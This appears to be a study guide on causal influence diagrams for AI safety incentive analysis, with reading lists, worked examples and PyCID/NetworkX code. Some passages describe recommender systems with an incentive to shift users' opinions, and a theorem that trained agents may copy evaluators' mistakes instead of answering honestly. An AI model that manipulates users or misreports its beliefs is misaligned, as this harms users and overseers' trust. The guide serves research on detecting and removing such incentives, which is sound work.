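*Agent Incentives* also describes a repair, in which the designers reward the recommender for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions predicts, instead of for actual clicks. No path then leads from the posts through the later opinions to the utility, so the incentive disappears. The arrow from posts to later opinions remains, so the system may still shift opinions as a side effect. Carey, Fox and Everitt compare two broader remedies. An impact measure penalises the system for changing the user's preferences. A path-specific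 objective only stops rewarding it for changes that happen along a chosen path, so the system tries neither to cause nor to prevent them.

The tests apply to one decision at a time, so they can give the wrong answer when a system has several learners. In an actor-critic system, the actor chooses actions and the critic scores them. The actor's utility is its score, and the state of the world isn't on any directed path from the action to that score, so the test shows no incentive to control the state. But training pushes the critic to predict real reward, and the actor ends up behaving as if it wanted to control the state and get more reward. Everitt and colleagues give this example as a reason to extend the theory to several agents.

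Their post also discusses two ways to extend the single-decision tests to larger problems. The first treats a whole policy as a single decision, but it works only with one agent and doesn't show which action an incentive belongs to. The second holds every other agent's policy fixed, which is reasonable only if those agents wouldn't adapt.

### What the agents know about a change

The textbooks also omit the distinction between pre-policy and post-policy interventions, which the first section introduced with a lottery for university places. The example of the gardener and the birds shows how much the two can differ.

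In the equilibrium worked out earlier, the gardener never waters, because the birds could tell from a running sprinkler that the grass is new. Now suppose somebody keeps the birds away.

- If the gardener has already settled on a policy and doesn't hear about it, nothing changes. The gardener still never waters and gets 0. This is a post-policy intervention.
- If the gardener knows before choosing a policy, watering new grass is safe and pays 3. Old grass still isn't worth watering. Grass is new with probability 0.4, so the gardener expects 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. This is a pre-policy intervention.

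The timer that waters all grass was worth 0.6 to the gardener only because the birds knew about it. If they don't know, they take a running sprinkler as a sign of new grass and come every time, which gives the gardener −1 and the birds −0.2.

| Intervention | Gardener's payoff if post-policy | Gardener's payoff if pre-policy |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the birds away | 0 | 1.2 |
| Water all grass with a timer | −1 | 0.6 |

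The standard notation do(birds = stay) doesn't show whether the intervention happens before or after the agent chooses its policy. *Agency from a causal perspective*, by MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, distinguishes the two by giving every variable a second node, called its mechanism. The mechanism of a chance variable is its probability distribution, and the mechanism of a decision is the agent's policy. A pre-policy intervention sets the mechanism, while a post-policy intervention sets the variable itself. An arrow from a mechanism to a policy means that the agent would take that mechanism into account when choosing the policy.

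These arrows should be familiar from Koller and Milch's work on games. The birds' policy is strategically relevant to the gardener, so an arrow runs from the birds' policy to the gardener's. Changing the birds' policy can therefore change what the gardener does, but changing only the birds' action on the day can't, because no arrow leads from that action to the gardener's policy.

*Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* (2024) has a second practice example, which makes every worker in the hiring game hard-working. Before this change, in the mixed equilibrium from the first section, a quarter of workers have degrees and all of them get jobs. Four in five of the rest also get jobs, so a worker's chance of a job is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.85. If the change is post-policy, workers go to university half the time and the chance is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. If it is pre-policy, the firm knows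 that everyone is hard-working and every worker gets a job. The paper gives 9/10 for the unaltered game, but that is the chance for hard-working workers only.

Some agents may know about a change when others don't. *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games* handles this by listing the agents who can adapt. Carey and colleagues give an example closer to AI safety, where a helper system gives feedback to a learning system. If somebody alters the helper so that it always approves, what the learner does next depends on whether it knows about the change.

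The distinction between pre-policy and post-policy changes also clarifies the four incentives. Value of information compares an agent that sees a variable with one that doesn't, and lets each choose its best policy, so it concerns a pre-policy change. A response incentive concerns a post-policy change, because it is about what an agent with a settled policy would do if the variable changed. The distinction is mostly a matter of labelling when there is a single agent, but with several it explains why extra information can do harm, as it did when the birds could see the sprinkler.

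### What to read, and in what order

The Causal Incentives Working Group sends newcomers to its blog sequence, *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AGI*. The five tasks require only two of its five posts.

1. Read the second post, *Causality: A Brief Introduction*, by Hammond, Everitt and colleagues. It assumes only basic conditional probability and introduces all nine kinds of model in about 1,750 words. Anyone who has read the *Primer* can skim the first half.
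2. Read the fourth post, *Incentives from a causal perspective*, which explains the four incentives with one example about a lawn.
3. Do the short example in Everitt, Carey and colleagues, in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, described below.
4. Read *Agent Incentives* for the exact definitions. It is dense, and much easier for someone who already knows d-separation and structural causal models.
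5. Read section 2 of Hammond and colleagues' *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (pages 7 to 13), then section 4.2 on interventions (pages 21 to 23).

The second post changes an assumption partway through, which will confuse readers who don't notice. The sprinkler is at first on 30% of the time, but the counterfactual example assumes that it is on whenever it isn't raining. With a 30% chance of rain, that would be 70% of the time. Under this new assumption, if the sprinkler is on, it can't be raining, so without the sprinkler the grass would certainly not have been green. In the first section's version, where rain and sprinkler are independent, the chance that the grass would have been green was 0.3. Both answers are correct under their own assumptions.

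The example in *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* comes closest to an exercise with an answer. An agent sees a state S1 and chooses an action A1. Both affect the next state S2, which determines the reward R2. The reader can cover the answers and work out which incentives each variable admits. S1 has value of information, a response incentive and value of control, but no instrumental control incentive, because A1 comes too late to affect it. S2 and R2 have value of control and an instrumental control incentive, but no value of information or response incentive.

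That post also lists terms that have been renamed, which helps when reading older papers. Value of information used to be called an "observation incentive", value of control an "intervention incentive", and an instrumental control incentive a "control incentive".

Readers can leave the remaining posts for later. The first, by Everitt and colleagues, explains why agency and causality matter for safety. The third mostly discusses different dimensions of agency. Its diagram of mechanism nodes and its second footnote are enough to understand the distinction above. The fifth applies the theory to reward hacking.

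People who prefer lectures can watch the tutorial Carey, Fox and Everitt gave at the UAI conference on artificial intelligence in July 2023. Class Central's *UAI 2023 Tutorial* lists the video at 1 hour 36 minutes, and the slides are free. The slides move too fast to replace the posts but cover fairness, generalisation and human control in more depth.

The part on human control has a result that makes good practice in causal notation. An overseer can order an AI system to shut down, and S = 0 means that the system is off. The result needs three conditions:

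- Obedience: the system shuts down whenever the overseer orders it to.
- Vigilance: the overseer gives the order whenever, given what they can see, expected utility is lower than it would be with the system off.
- Caution: if the system were always switched off, expected utility would be at least zero.

Together these guarantee that expected utility is at least zero. The slides state this without a proof, but a reader can supply one. When the overseer gives the order, the system is off, so utility is the same as under do(S = 0). When the overseer doesn't give it, vigilance implies that expected utility is at least as high as under do(S = 0). Averaged over both cases, expected utility is therefore at least as high as under do(S = 0), and caution implies that expected utility under do(S = 0) is at least zero.

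Carey's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* (2024), has the fullest account. Chapter 2 gives 19 pages of background, a gentler introduction for anyone who gets stuck on *Agent Incentives*. Chapter 3 is an extended version of that conference paper, also available in the later revisions of a preprint, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020). It adds material on problems that involve several decisions and on impact incentives, which include influence that is only a side effect. The four pages on limitations near the end of the thesis are worth reading early.

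| Material | Length | Assumes | Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts 2 and 4 of the sequence | Under 2,000 words each | Conditional probability | Worked examples only |
| *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams* | One long post | A little reinforcement learning | One short example with answers |
| *Agent Incentives* | 9 pages | Some causality; patience with notation | Two worked examples |
| *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, sections 2 and 4.2 | About 10 pages of more than 70 | Graphical models and game theory | Worked examples only |
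| UAI 2023 tutorial | 1 hour 36 minutes, plus slides | Conditional probability; moves quickly | None |
| Carey's thesis, chapters 2 and 3 | 56 pages of about 190 | Probability, some mathematical maturity | Worked examples and proofs |

Vonk and colleagues' paper also joins causality to game theory and could replace section 2 of *Reasoning about Causality in Games*. But Vonk and colleagues work through only post-policy interventions and refer readers to Hammond and colleagues for pre-policy ones.

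### Two papers to try afterwards

Reading a paper that the tutorials don't discuss is a fair test of whether you have understood the material. A good first choice is *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026), which studies how to train a capable AI system to report its beliefs honestly, even about things its developers can't see.

Their main example is a system that answers questions about the weather. Sunshine affects the measured temperature, rainfall and wind speed. The system sees these measurements and a question, then gives an answer. Its reward depends on the question, the answer and the measurements. No arrow runs from sunshine to the reward, because the developers have no record of the sunshine and can't mark answers about it.

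Sunshine is in the same position in this diagram as race is in the grade predictor. It can have a response incentive because a path runs from it through the measurements to the answer. But observing the sunshine directly as well would not help the system get more reward, because the measurements it already has block every path from sunshine to the reward. Training on this reward therefore gives the system no reason to find out about the sunshine for its own sake.

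The paper then distinguishes truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it reports what the agent thinks most likely. A football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time is honest but not truthful when they are wrong. Friedl and colleagues prove that truthfulness and honesty coincide for sufficiently capable agents with enough information, so rewarding correct answers might seem enough to make such agents honest.

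Their impossibility theorem explains why it isn't. Suppose an engineer trains a model to judge whether code is correct, and labels every training example correctly. The model could learn a policy of reporting its own best guess, or one of predicting what the engineer would say. Both policies give the same answers in training, so they earn the same reward. They differ only later, on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice, which the second policy calls correct because the engineer would. If the training method doesn't distinguish between agents that do equally well in training, it may produce either one.

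The theorem rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't show that a trained system will be dishonest. A second, stronger theorem shows that if the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that adapts optimally will copy the evaluator instead of answering honestly.

The paper goes beyond the tutorials in two ways. It lets an intervention replace a variable's whole distribution, as when the reports start to come from a hotter country. It also defines an agent as a rule that gives a policy for every such change, which is the pre-policy idea again. For example, a robustly capable agent stops relying on the wind gauge if it knows the gauge has jammed at "no wind".

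Examining the assumptions is good practice for the fifth task. They require the developers and the agent to divide the world into the same variables. The stronger theorem also requires that the agent's answer not affect anything that in turn affects the reward. An answer to a question about the weather plausibly meets that condition, but a recommendation that changes the user's opinions doesn't.

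The second paper, Rajcic and Søgaard's *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), attacks the formalism. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a causal influence diagram treats everything except one agent as random, that goals have no definite level of detail (a mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just food), and that adding a second agent makes the calculations intractable. They conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The working group concedes part of this. MacDermott and colleagues treat agency as relative to the variables in the model, and in the comments under the second post its authors accept that causality also depends on the choice of variables. The problem of vague goals is serious for anyone trying to discover what goals a trained system has, but much less so for incentive analysis, where the engineers wrote the reward. The objection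 about a second agent seems weaker. Causal games are designed for several agents, and although large ones can be very slow to solve, the diagrams in safety papers are usually small. Rajcic and Søgaard's example also has a flaw that a fluent reader should spot. Two mice move simultaneously, yet each observes the other's move, which puts a loop in the graph. If neither can see the other's move, the diagram has no loop, and the mutual dependence appears only in the relevance graph.

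### What is missing

None of this material has a problem set, and only the one-step example is designed to let readers check their own work. The second post draws the gardener and birds game but gives no payoffs, so readers can't solve it as it stands. This is a problem for someone studying alone, because important mistakes, such as forgetting to delete a useless observation before testing for a response incentive, are easy to make without noticing.

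The best workaround is to copy the diagrams from *Agent Incentives* and the fourth post without their labels, apply the four tests, and compare the answers with the text. Removing or adding one arrow makes a new exercise with no printed answer, but PyCID, the group's Python library, can check many of these exercises.

The tutorials have also fallen behind the research. According to its introduction, the sequence would cover generalisation, fairness and corrigibility (whether a system accepts correction), but none of the five posts is devoted to them, and the slides are the easiest substitute. In the third post, the group promises a later one on why an agent that adapts well must have a causal model. They published that result in a 2024 research paper, *Robust agents learn causal world models*, and it is one of the results Friedl and colleagues build on. In *Causal Foundations of Collective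 Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) ask when a group of simple agents amounts to a single agent with its own goals. The slides list that as an open question, and the sequence has no post on the answer.

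## Which software can analyse influence diagrams and games, and does it still run?

PyCID, a free Python library from the Causal Incentives Working Group, covers nearly everything in the five tasks. But it was last released in September 2023 and probably won't run with current versions of the libraries it needs, so it's worth trying with older versions. If that fails, a few lines of code using NetworkX, a Python library for graphs, can replace two of the four incentive tests, and newer packages such as pyAgrum and Gambit can solve the decisions and games.

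### What PyCID does

PyCID has three main classes. `CausalBayesianNetwork` stores a graph with its probabilities and computes the effects of interventions. `CID` adds one agent's decisions and utilities and finds the optimal policy. `MACID` handles several agents and finds Nash and subgame perfect equilibria. All three extend a class from pgmpy, a general library for probabilistic graphical models (Fox, Everitt and colleagues, 2021, *PyCID*).

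The Causal Incentives project's *PyCID* page links to four tutorial notebooks, one for each class and one on incentive analysis. They open in Colab, Google's service for running Python in a browser. Someone who already knows d-separation can skim the notebook on causal Bayesian networks and spend most of their time on the one on incentive analysis.

This program builds the grade predictor from the tutorials, lists its incentives and solves it with the numbers used earlier:

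```python
import pycid

# Arrows first, then which nodes are decisions and utilities.
cid = pycid.CID(
    [("Race", "School"), ("School", "Education"),
     ("Education", "Grade"), ("Grade", "Accuracy"),
     ("School", "Prediction"), ("Gender", "Prediction"),
     ("Prediction", "Accuracy")],
    decisions=["Prediction"], utilities=["Accuracy"])

# The incentive tests need only the graph.
print(pycid.admits_voi_list(cid, "Prediction"))  # value of information
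print(pycid.admits_ri_list(cid, "Prediction"))   # response incentive
print(pycid.admits_voc_list(cid))                # value of control
print(pycid.admits_ici_list(cid, "Prediction"))  # instrumental control

# Solving the diagram needs numbers. Argument names must match node names.
cid.add_cpds(
    Race=pycid.discrete_uniform([0, 1]),
    Gender=pycid.discrete_uniform([0, 1]),
    School=lambda Race: pycid.noisy_copy(
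        Race, probability=0.8, domain=[0, 1]),
    Education=lambda School: School,
    Grade=lambda Education: pycid.bernoulli(0.7 if Education else 0.4),
    Prediction=[0, 1],                           # the agent's options
    Accuracy=lambda Grade, Prediction: int(Grade == Prediction))

policy = cid.solve()
cid.add_cpds(policy["Prediction"])               # adopt the best policy
print(cid.expected_utility(context={}))          # should be 0.65
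```

The four lists should match the table of incentives for the grade predictor, except that `Prediction` should appear next to `Accuracy` in the list of instrumental control incentives. In Fox and colleagues' recommender example, PyCID includes the decision itself in that list.

Adding `intervention={"Prediction": 1}` to the last call forces a high prediction for everyone and should give 0.55. This is a post-policy intervention. For a pre-policy one in PyCID, the user changes a distribution, resets `Prediction=[0, 1]` and calls `solve` again. Suppose students from school 2 now get high grades 60% of the time instead of 40%. Without the reset and second `solve`, the old policy still predicts low grades for them, so accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55. Solving again gives a policy that predicts high grades for everyone, with an accuracy of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.65.

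Games use the same syntax, with a list of decisions and utilities for each agent. The game between the gardener and the birds is a good test because `get_ne(solver="enumpure")` should return exactly one equilibrium, in which nobody waters and the birds come only if the sprinkler is running.

Fox and colleagues provide another test, in which two self-driving taxis each choose between an expensive hotel and a cheap one. The second taxi sees where the first has stopped. Each cell gives the first taxi's payoff, then the second's.

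| | Second taxi: expensive | Second taxi: cheap |
|---|---|---|
| First taxi: expensive | 2, 2 | 5, 3 |
| First taxi: cheap | 3, 5 | 1, 1 |

PyCID finds three pure equilibria, but only one is subgame perfect. In that one, the first taxi stops at the expensive hotel and the second goes to whichever hotel the first did not choose. In another, the second taxi threatens to stop at the expensive hotel whatever the first does, so the first goes to the cheap one. If the first taxi stopped at the expensive hotel anyway, carrying out the threat would earn the second taxi 2 instead of 3. Working out the third equilibrium by hand is a good exercise.

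### What it can't do

PyCID's incentive tests cover only diagrams with one agent and one decision. In 2021, Fox and colleagues planned to extend the tests to several decisions and several agents, and to add structural causal models. PyCID added support for mixed equilibria in 2022, but the page for the current version still describes the incentive tests as limited to a single decision.

PyCID lacks structural causal models, so it can't compute counterfactuals. It can quantify value of information and value of control, but it gives only a yes or no for the other two incentives. To see how many applicants would get a different prediction if their race were different, a reader has to code the three steps (update, intervene, predict) separately.

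Every variable must also have finitely many values, and preferably few. PyCID turns each relationship into a table, so a yes/no variable with ten yes/no parents needs a table with 1,024 columns. The number of policies in a game grows faster, since an agent that sees k yes/no facts before a yes/no choice has 2^(2^k) deterministic policies, which is 16 for two facts, 65,536 for four and more than four billion for five. To find equilibria, PyCID converts the diagram to a game tree and passes it to Gambit, an older program for solving games, so Gambit's limits also apply. These limits don't matter much for the diagrams in the safety papers, most of which are small.

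### Does it still run?

PyCID is likely to cause problems, judging by its history. Its developers published 14 versions on PyPI, the main Python package index, the first in March 2021 and the last, 0.8.2, on 19 September 2023. Ecosyste.ms, a service that tracks open-source software, had recorded no later changes to the code as of August 2025. It counted 41 downloads in a month and 14 open issues. The developers label the package "Alpha".

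Ecosyste.ms' *GitHub / causalincentives/pycid issues and pull requests* lists two bug reports from early 2024 that are directly relevant to the five tasks. One user couldn't install PyCID with pip, Python's usual installer. Another, apparently the Vonk who wrote about military deterrence, found that PyCID failed to calculate a Nash equilibrium in a game where agents remember everything. The cause of either problem isn't clear from the titles. PyCID has so few users that other bugs could easily go unreported.

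The more serious problem is that PyCID extends a pgmpy class that has since been renamed. Pgmpy's Bayesian network class was first called `BayesianModel` and later `BayesianNetwork`. Version 1.0.0 replaced both names with `DiscreteBayesianNetwork`, according to Safety's *Pgmpy*, a copy of the library's changelog. `import pycid` will almost certainly fail unless pip installs an older version of pgmpy.

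There is a precedent for this. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pycid* shows that in 2021 the developers tied PyCID 0.2.8 to pgmpy 0.1.13, because later versions caused bugs. The page for 0.8.2 gives no such list, but pgmpy's changelog suggests a reasonable first attempt:

```bash
python3.10 -m venv cid-env
source cid-env/bin/activate
python -m pip install pycid "pgmpy==0.1.23" "networkx<3.2" "numpy<2"
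```

Each restriction has a reason:

- **pgmpy 0.1.23** still has the class that PyCID extends. It also predates the larger internal changes in 0.1.24, which added PyTorch as an alternative way of doing the calculations.
- **NetworkX below 3.2** avoids an incompatibility that pgmpy's developers fixed only in 0.1.25.
- **NumPy below 2** is a precaution, since NumPy 2 came out in 2024, after PyCID's last release.
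- **Python 3.10** is the safest choice because pgmpy added support for 3.11 in 0.1.24.

This combination is an informed guess and doesn't come from PyCID's developers. The grade predictor program tests most of it, and the gardener and birds game tests the link to Gambit. If the grade predictor runs but the game fails, the cause is probably PyGambit, Gambit's Python package, and installing a version from before September 2023 may fix it.

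The notebooks have the same problem. Colab supplies recent versions of Python and the common libraries, so "no further setup" is probably no longer true. Running the notebooks from the GitHub repository inside the environment above is more likely to work than repairing them in Colab.

*Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (July 2025) has a language model draw a diagram of its task before acting. The method uses PyCID to store the diagram, and a separate function checks for loops and disconnected parts. This is mild evidence that PyCID's graph functions were still usable in 2025, but it doesn't show that the equilibrium solver was. The check also can't detect a missing arrow, which is the more dangerous mistake in incentive analysis.

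Readers who run code from the 2021 paper on the current version of PyCID will hit two further errors. The paper describes version 0.2.6, in which a function referred to its parent variables in lower case. Since version 0.7 the case has to match, so the Causal Incentives project has changed its introductory example from `lambda s, d: s * d` to `lambda S, D: S * D`. Version 0.8 replaced `get_all_pure_ne`, the paper's command for finding equilibria, with `get_ne`. The project suggests staying on 0.2.8 as an alternative to updating old code, but that requires a 2021 version of pgmpy, and updating the code is much easier.

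### The alternatives

No other library here does everything PyCID does, but several do one part of the job better.

| Library | One agent's decisions | Several agents | Interventions | Incentive criteria | Latest version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyCID | Yes | Yes, through Gambit | Yes | All four, for one decision | 0.8.2, September 2023 |
| pyAgrum | Yes | No | Yes, but not on influence diagrams | None built in | 3.1.0 |
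| pgmpy | No | No | Yes, and counterfactuals | None | 1.1.2, April 2026 |
| Gambit | Yes, as a one-player game | Yes | By editing the game | None | 17.0.0-beta.1, mid-2026 |
| scikit-agent | Yes, including continuous variables | Partly | By changing an equation | None | On PyPI, but no GitHub releases by January 2026 |

**pyAgrum** is the best replacement for single-agent problems. pyAgrum's *Influence Diagram and LIMIDS* describes a compact notation in which a star marks a decision and a dollar sign marks a utility. This line draws the umbrella problem with a forecast:

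```python
import pyagrum as gum
d = gum.fastID("Weather->Forecast->*Umbrella->$Utility;Weather->$Utility")
```

Once the user enters the probabilities and utilities, pyAgrum can compute the best decision and the maximum expected utility, which should be 75.6 for a forecast that is right 80% of the time. It can also solve LIMIDs, influence diagrams in which the agent may forget what it saw or did earlier. The user can switch perfect memory on or off, which makes pyAgrum useful for experiments with forgetful agents.

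The solver can also return a reduced version of the graph. If this drops the same useless observations as Everitt and colleagues' minimal reduction, one could test for response incentives and value of control by looking for directed paths in the reduced graph. This is worth checking on the grade predictor, where the arrow from gender should disappear.

pyAgrum has a separate class for causal models, which handles hidden variables and searches for back-door sets. This class extends a Bayesian network, not an influence diagram, so one can't simply intervene on a diagram with decisions in it. The way round this is to solve the diagram first, copy the optimal policy into a Bayesian network as an ordinary probability table, and then intervene. That gives the effect of a post-policy intervention. For a pre-policy one, the user has to change the influence diagram and solve it again.

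Fox and colleagues rejected pyAgrum in 2021 partly because they found it hard to install and it didn't support causal influence diagrams or multiple agents. They were explaining why they had written a rival, so their complaint about installation deserves some caution, but pyAgrum still lacks both features.

**pgmpy** computes the effects of interventions and counterfactuals, so it is a sensible choice for practising the material in the causality books. It can also read graphs from DAGitty and GeNIe. Its feature list includes no decision or utility nodes, but for a small decision problem one can enter each possible policy as an ordinary distribution, compute its expected utility and keep the best policy.

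**Gambit** is the obvious tool for the fourth task. It computes the equilibria of a game entered as a tree or a table, and it has a graphical interface, tutorials and a catalogue of well-known games. Its developers are active and list releases in August and September 2025. Gambit's *Install* page gives 17.0.0-beta.1 as the current stable release, but "beta" usually means a version still being tested, so a cautious user might prefer 16.7.0, which the installation instructions recommended shortly before.

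Gambit doesn't read influence diagrams or represent causal arrows, so the learner has to convert the diagram into a tree. This is good practice at first but becomes tedious. The learner also has to work out how to model interventions. To keep the birds away before the gardener chooses a policy, the learner replaces the birds' decision with a chance move that always comes out as "stay" and solves the game again. If the intervention comes after the gardener has chosen a policy, the learner keeps that policy and computes the payoffs in the altered game.

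A game as small as this one doesn't need a library at all. The following program tries all sixteen pairs of deterministic policies:

```python
from itertools import product

def payoffs(water, come):
    """water = (on old grass?, on new?); come = (if off?, if on?)"""
    gardener = birds = 0
    for new, p in ((0, 0.6), (1, 0.4)):
        on = water[new]
        c = come[on]
        gardener += p * (on * (3 if new else -1) - 4 * new * c)
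        birds += p * c * (1 if new else -1)
    return gardener, birds

rules = list(product((0, 1), repeat=2))
for w, c in product(rules, rules):
    g, b = payoffs(w, c)
    if (all(payoffs(w2, c)[0] <= g + 1e-9 for w2 in rules) and
            all(payoffs(w, c2)[1] <= b + 1e-9 for c2 in rules)):
        print(w, c, g, b)
```

It prints one line, `(0, 0) (0, 1) 0.0 0.0`, which is the equilibrium where nobody waters. `payoffs((0, 1), (0, 0))` gives the gardener 1.2, the value of watering new grass when the birds stay away.

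The program misses every equilibrium in which a player randomises. That matters little here, because nobody waters in any of those equilibria. In the hiring game, however, the program would miss the mixed equilibrium, so Gambit is worth using there.

**scikit-agent** is the newest of these libraries. Benthall and Lujan wrote it for economic models, and their May 2026 paper sets out the theory. Benthall had earlier contributed to PyCID and asked its developers for a value-of-information test that works with several agents. scikit-agent's *Science* lists Hammond and colleagues' paper on causal games as a key reference.

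The paper's structural causal decision model differs from the models in Hammond and colleagues' grid in three main ways. It allows limits on a decision, such as a rule that a consumer can't spend more than they have. It suits continuous variables, such as an amount of money. It can also leave some variables open, with neither an equation nor a probability distribution, so that one model's outputs can become another's inputs.

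Joining models in this way can greatly reduce the computation needed. For example, suppose a consumer decides how much to spend in each of two periods, and only the amount saved links the periods. You can find the best second-period choice for each level of savings, then use those results to make the first-period choice. With 1,000 possible policies in each period and ten levels of savings, this takes roughly 1,000 × 10 + 1,000 = 11,000 evaluations, whereas trying every pair of policies takes a million.

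The shortcut is safe if the second decision and what the consumer observes before it d-separate the linking variables from the second period's utility. Benthall and Lujan also consider a slightly different model, in which heavy spending in the first period makes the consumer harder to please in the second. Savings then no longer carry all the relevant information, so the link between the models must also include first-period spending, and the consumer must know that spending when making the second choice.

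In scikit-agent, the user marks a variable as a decision and lists what the agent observes. The user can also set upper and lower bounds on the decision and name the agent who makes it. scikit-agent's *User Guide* describes several solution methods, including neural networks. The software could suit a model of a recommender that nudges a person's opinions each day, since PyCID would require sorting those opinions into a few crude levels.

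But scikit-agent is a poor first tool for the five tasks. Its advertised features don't include incentive tests. It is presented as a toolkit for systems with several agents, but Benthall and Lujan's theory covers only one agent, and they leave equilibria to future work. The examples also assume some knowledge of economics.

Four other programs have narrower uses:

- DAGitty is handy for checking d-separation answers but has no decisions or utilities.
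- GeNIe is a graphical program for drawing and solving influence diagrams. It's free for academic use and may suit people who prefer not to program, but it has no equilibrium solver for games.
- DoWhy estimates causal effects from data. It's the right tool for measuring how far a deployed recommender shifts opinions, and of little use for analysing a diagram whose numbers the researcher chose.
- OpenSpiel, from Google DeepMind, is a collection of games and learning algorithms. It can show whether trained agents actually reach an equilibrium, but the user has to write each new game as code.

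### Two incentive tests in NetworkX

The tests for value of information and response incentives need only a graph and a d-separation function. NetworkX has both:

```python
import networkx as nx

def requisite(g, x, d, utilities):
    known = (set(g.predecessors(d)) | {d}) - {x}
    goals = set(utilities) & nx.descendants(g, d)
    return bool(goals) and not nx.is_d_separator(g, {x}, goals, known)

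def value_of_information(g, x, d, utilities):
    if x == d or x in nx.descendants(g, d):
        return False
    h = g.copy()
    h.add_edge(x, d)
    return requisite(h, x, d, utilities)

def response_incentive(g, x, d, utilities):
    h = g.copy()
    h.remove_edges_from([(p, d) for p in g.predecessors(d)
                         if not requisite(g, p, d, utilities)])
    return x != d and nx.has_path(h, x, d)
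```

`requisite` runs the open-path test from the tutorials, counting only utilities that the decision can affect. `value_of_information` applies this test to the given variable, and `response_incentive` uses it to build the minimal reduction.

The code requires NetworkX 3.3 or later. Older versions, including the one in the PyCID environment above, call the d-separation function `d_separated`.

To run the tests on the grade predictor:

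```python
g = nx.DiGraph([
    ("Race", "School"), ("School", "Education"), ("Education", "Grade"),
    ("Grade", "Accuracy"), ("School", "Prediction"),
    ("Gender", "Prediction"), ("Prediction", "Accuracy")])

for x in g:
    print(x, value_of_information(g, x, "Prediction", ["Accuracy"]),
          response_incentive(g, x, "Prediction", ["Accuracy"]))
```

The output should match the first two columns of the earlier table of incentives for the grade predictor, and `Prediction` should fail both tests. If you run `g.remove_edge("School", "Prediction")` and then repeat the loop, both results for race should reverse.

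The remaining two criteria, for value of control and instrumental control incentives, need no new tools beyond `nx.has_path`.

### Is it worth writing them oneself?

The best reason to do so is that the typical mistakes in the code are also the typical mistakes in understanding, and the grade predictor exposes most of them. Someone who forgets to treat the decision as known will find that race and gender both have value of information, while someone who skips the reduction will find that gender has a response incentive. The learner can tell from either wrong answer which part of the definition they missed.

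Testing a program on the grade predictor won't reveal whether it counts utilities the decision can't affect, because that diagram has only one utility. Suppose a gardener sees the weather, enjoys sunny days, and earns a fixed fee for running the sprinkler. Weather affects the enjoyment, and the sprinkler affects only the fee, so seeing the weather has no value for this decision. A program that counts the enjoyment will wrongly find that it does. This diagram is worth adding to a learner's tests.

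Home-made functions are also easy to run in a loop that deletes each arrow in turn and lists the incentives that appear or vanish. This quickly shows which assumptions a result depends on. Twenty lines of code with one dependency are also much easier to keep working than a library that nobody maintains.

The drawback is that a faulty graphical test returns a believable yes or no instead of crashing, so a researcher who relies on it may publish the mistake. For research, it's safer to compare the results with PyCID's on many graphs. PyCID can generate random diagrams, although the generator sometimes hangs, according to a bug report that was still open in 2024. Another check is to fill a diagram with random numbers and compute the value of information directly, which should be zero wherever the test gives "no".

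Writing the tests also gives a learner practice in only part of the work. The functions accept any graph without loops, so they can't detect a missing arrow, and they don't show which path produced an incentive. A learner who runs them too early may stop tracing paths by hand, the skill that helps most in drawing the next diagram.

On balance, the exercise is worth doing if the learner first works through the grade predictor on paper and then writes the functions without looking at the ones above. Copying them would produce a working tool but teach very little. Writing an equilibrium solver is less worthwhile. A short loop can find pure equilibria, but mixed ones require algorithms that Gambit already has, and coding those teaches nothing about incentives.

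## What is known about how people learn this material, and how far can AI assistants help?

A brief search found no study that compares any of the books, courses or tutorials described so far. The closest evidence comes from university courses on causal reasoning, where students did about as well online as in lectures, and those who did more exercises got better marks. AI assistants seem to help people who ask them for explanations, but in several trials people who had used one did worse once they lost access to it.

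### Lectures, online modules and exercises

*Replacing Lecture with Web-Based Course Materials*, by Scheines, Leinhardt and colleagues, compared two versions of a one-semester course on causal and statistical reasoning. More than 650 students at two American universities took the course in 2000 and 2001. Some attended lectures, while others worked through online modules that asked two or three questions after every page or so. Both groups also had a weekly discussion class.

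In the first year, students who wanted the online version entered a lottery for it, and the winners' exam results didn't differ significantly from the losers'. In the second year, students chose which version to take. After adjusting for a test at the start of the course, the online students scored about 4 points higher out of 100 on the final exam in one class, and about 5 points higher in another, where the adjustment also included attendance at discussions. Both differences fell just short of statistical significance, and students who choose an online course may differ from the others in ways the first test missed. Similarly, Shute, Gawlick-Grendell and colleagues (1996) found in *An experiential system for learning probability* that students learned as much from a computer program as from a lecture, and that both groups learned more than students who had no teaching.

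The exercises seem to have mattered more than the format. The average online student attempted half of the optional questions. Among the 52 with complete records, those who attempted more did better on the quizzes and the final exam, even after adjusting for their initial scores. Students who printed the modules to read on paper tended to skip the questions and did slightly worse. Each discussion class a student attended was associated with nearly two extra points on the final exam. Among students in the lecture version, attendance at discussions predicted exam results about four times as strongly as attendance at lectures. Some of these differences must arise because keen students do more of everything.

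A machine learning researcher is more used to formal methods than those students were, and may need fewer exercises. But someone studying alone has no deadlines or discussion class, and can easily keep reading without attempting any exercises. This is a modest reason to prefer the *Primer* and Bonanno's textbook to *Causality* and *Essentials of Game Theory*, which have no exercises. It's also a reason to find someone to argue about diagrams with. Carnegie Mellon University's *Causal and Statistical Reasoning Online Module* describes an online version of the course, but the course is meant to help people judge claims in the news and will be too basic for most readers of this report.

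### What students get wrong

In *Teaching the Normative Theory of Causal Reasoning*, Scheines, Easterday and Danks looked more closely at which skills students learn. Fifteen students spent about a month in 2004 studying causal graphs, interventions and d-separation. They then had to work out the arrows among three variables from facts about which variables were independent, and could run simulated experiments to get more facts. All 15 could tell a direct cause from an indirect one. Fourteen chose the right graph from four possibilities, and 11 did so from eighteen.

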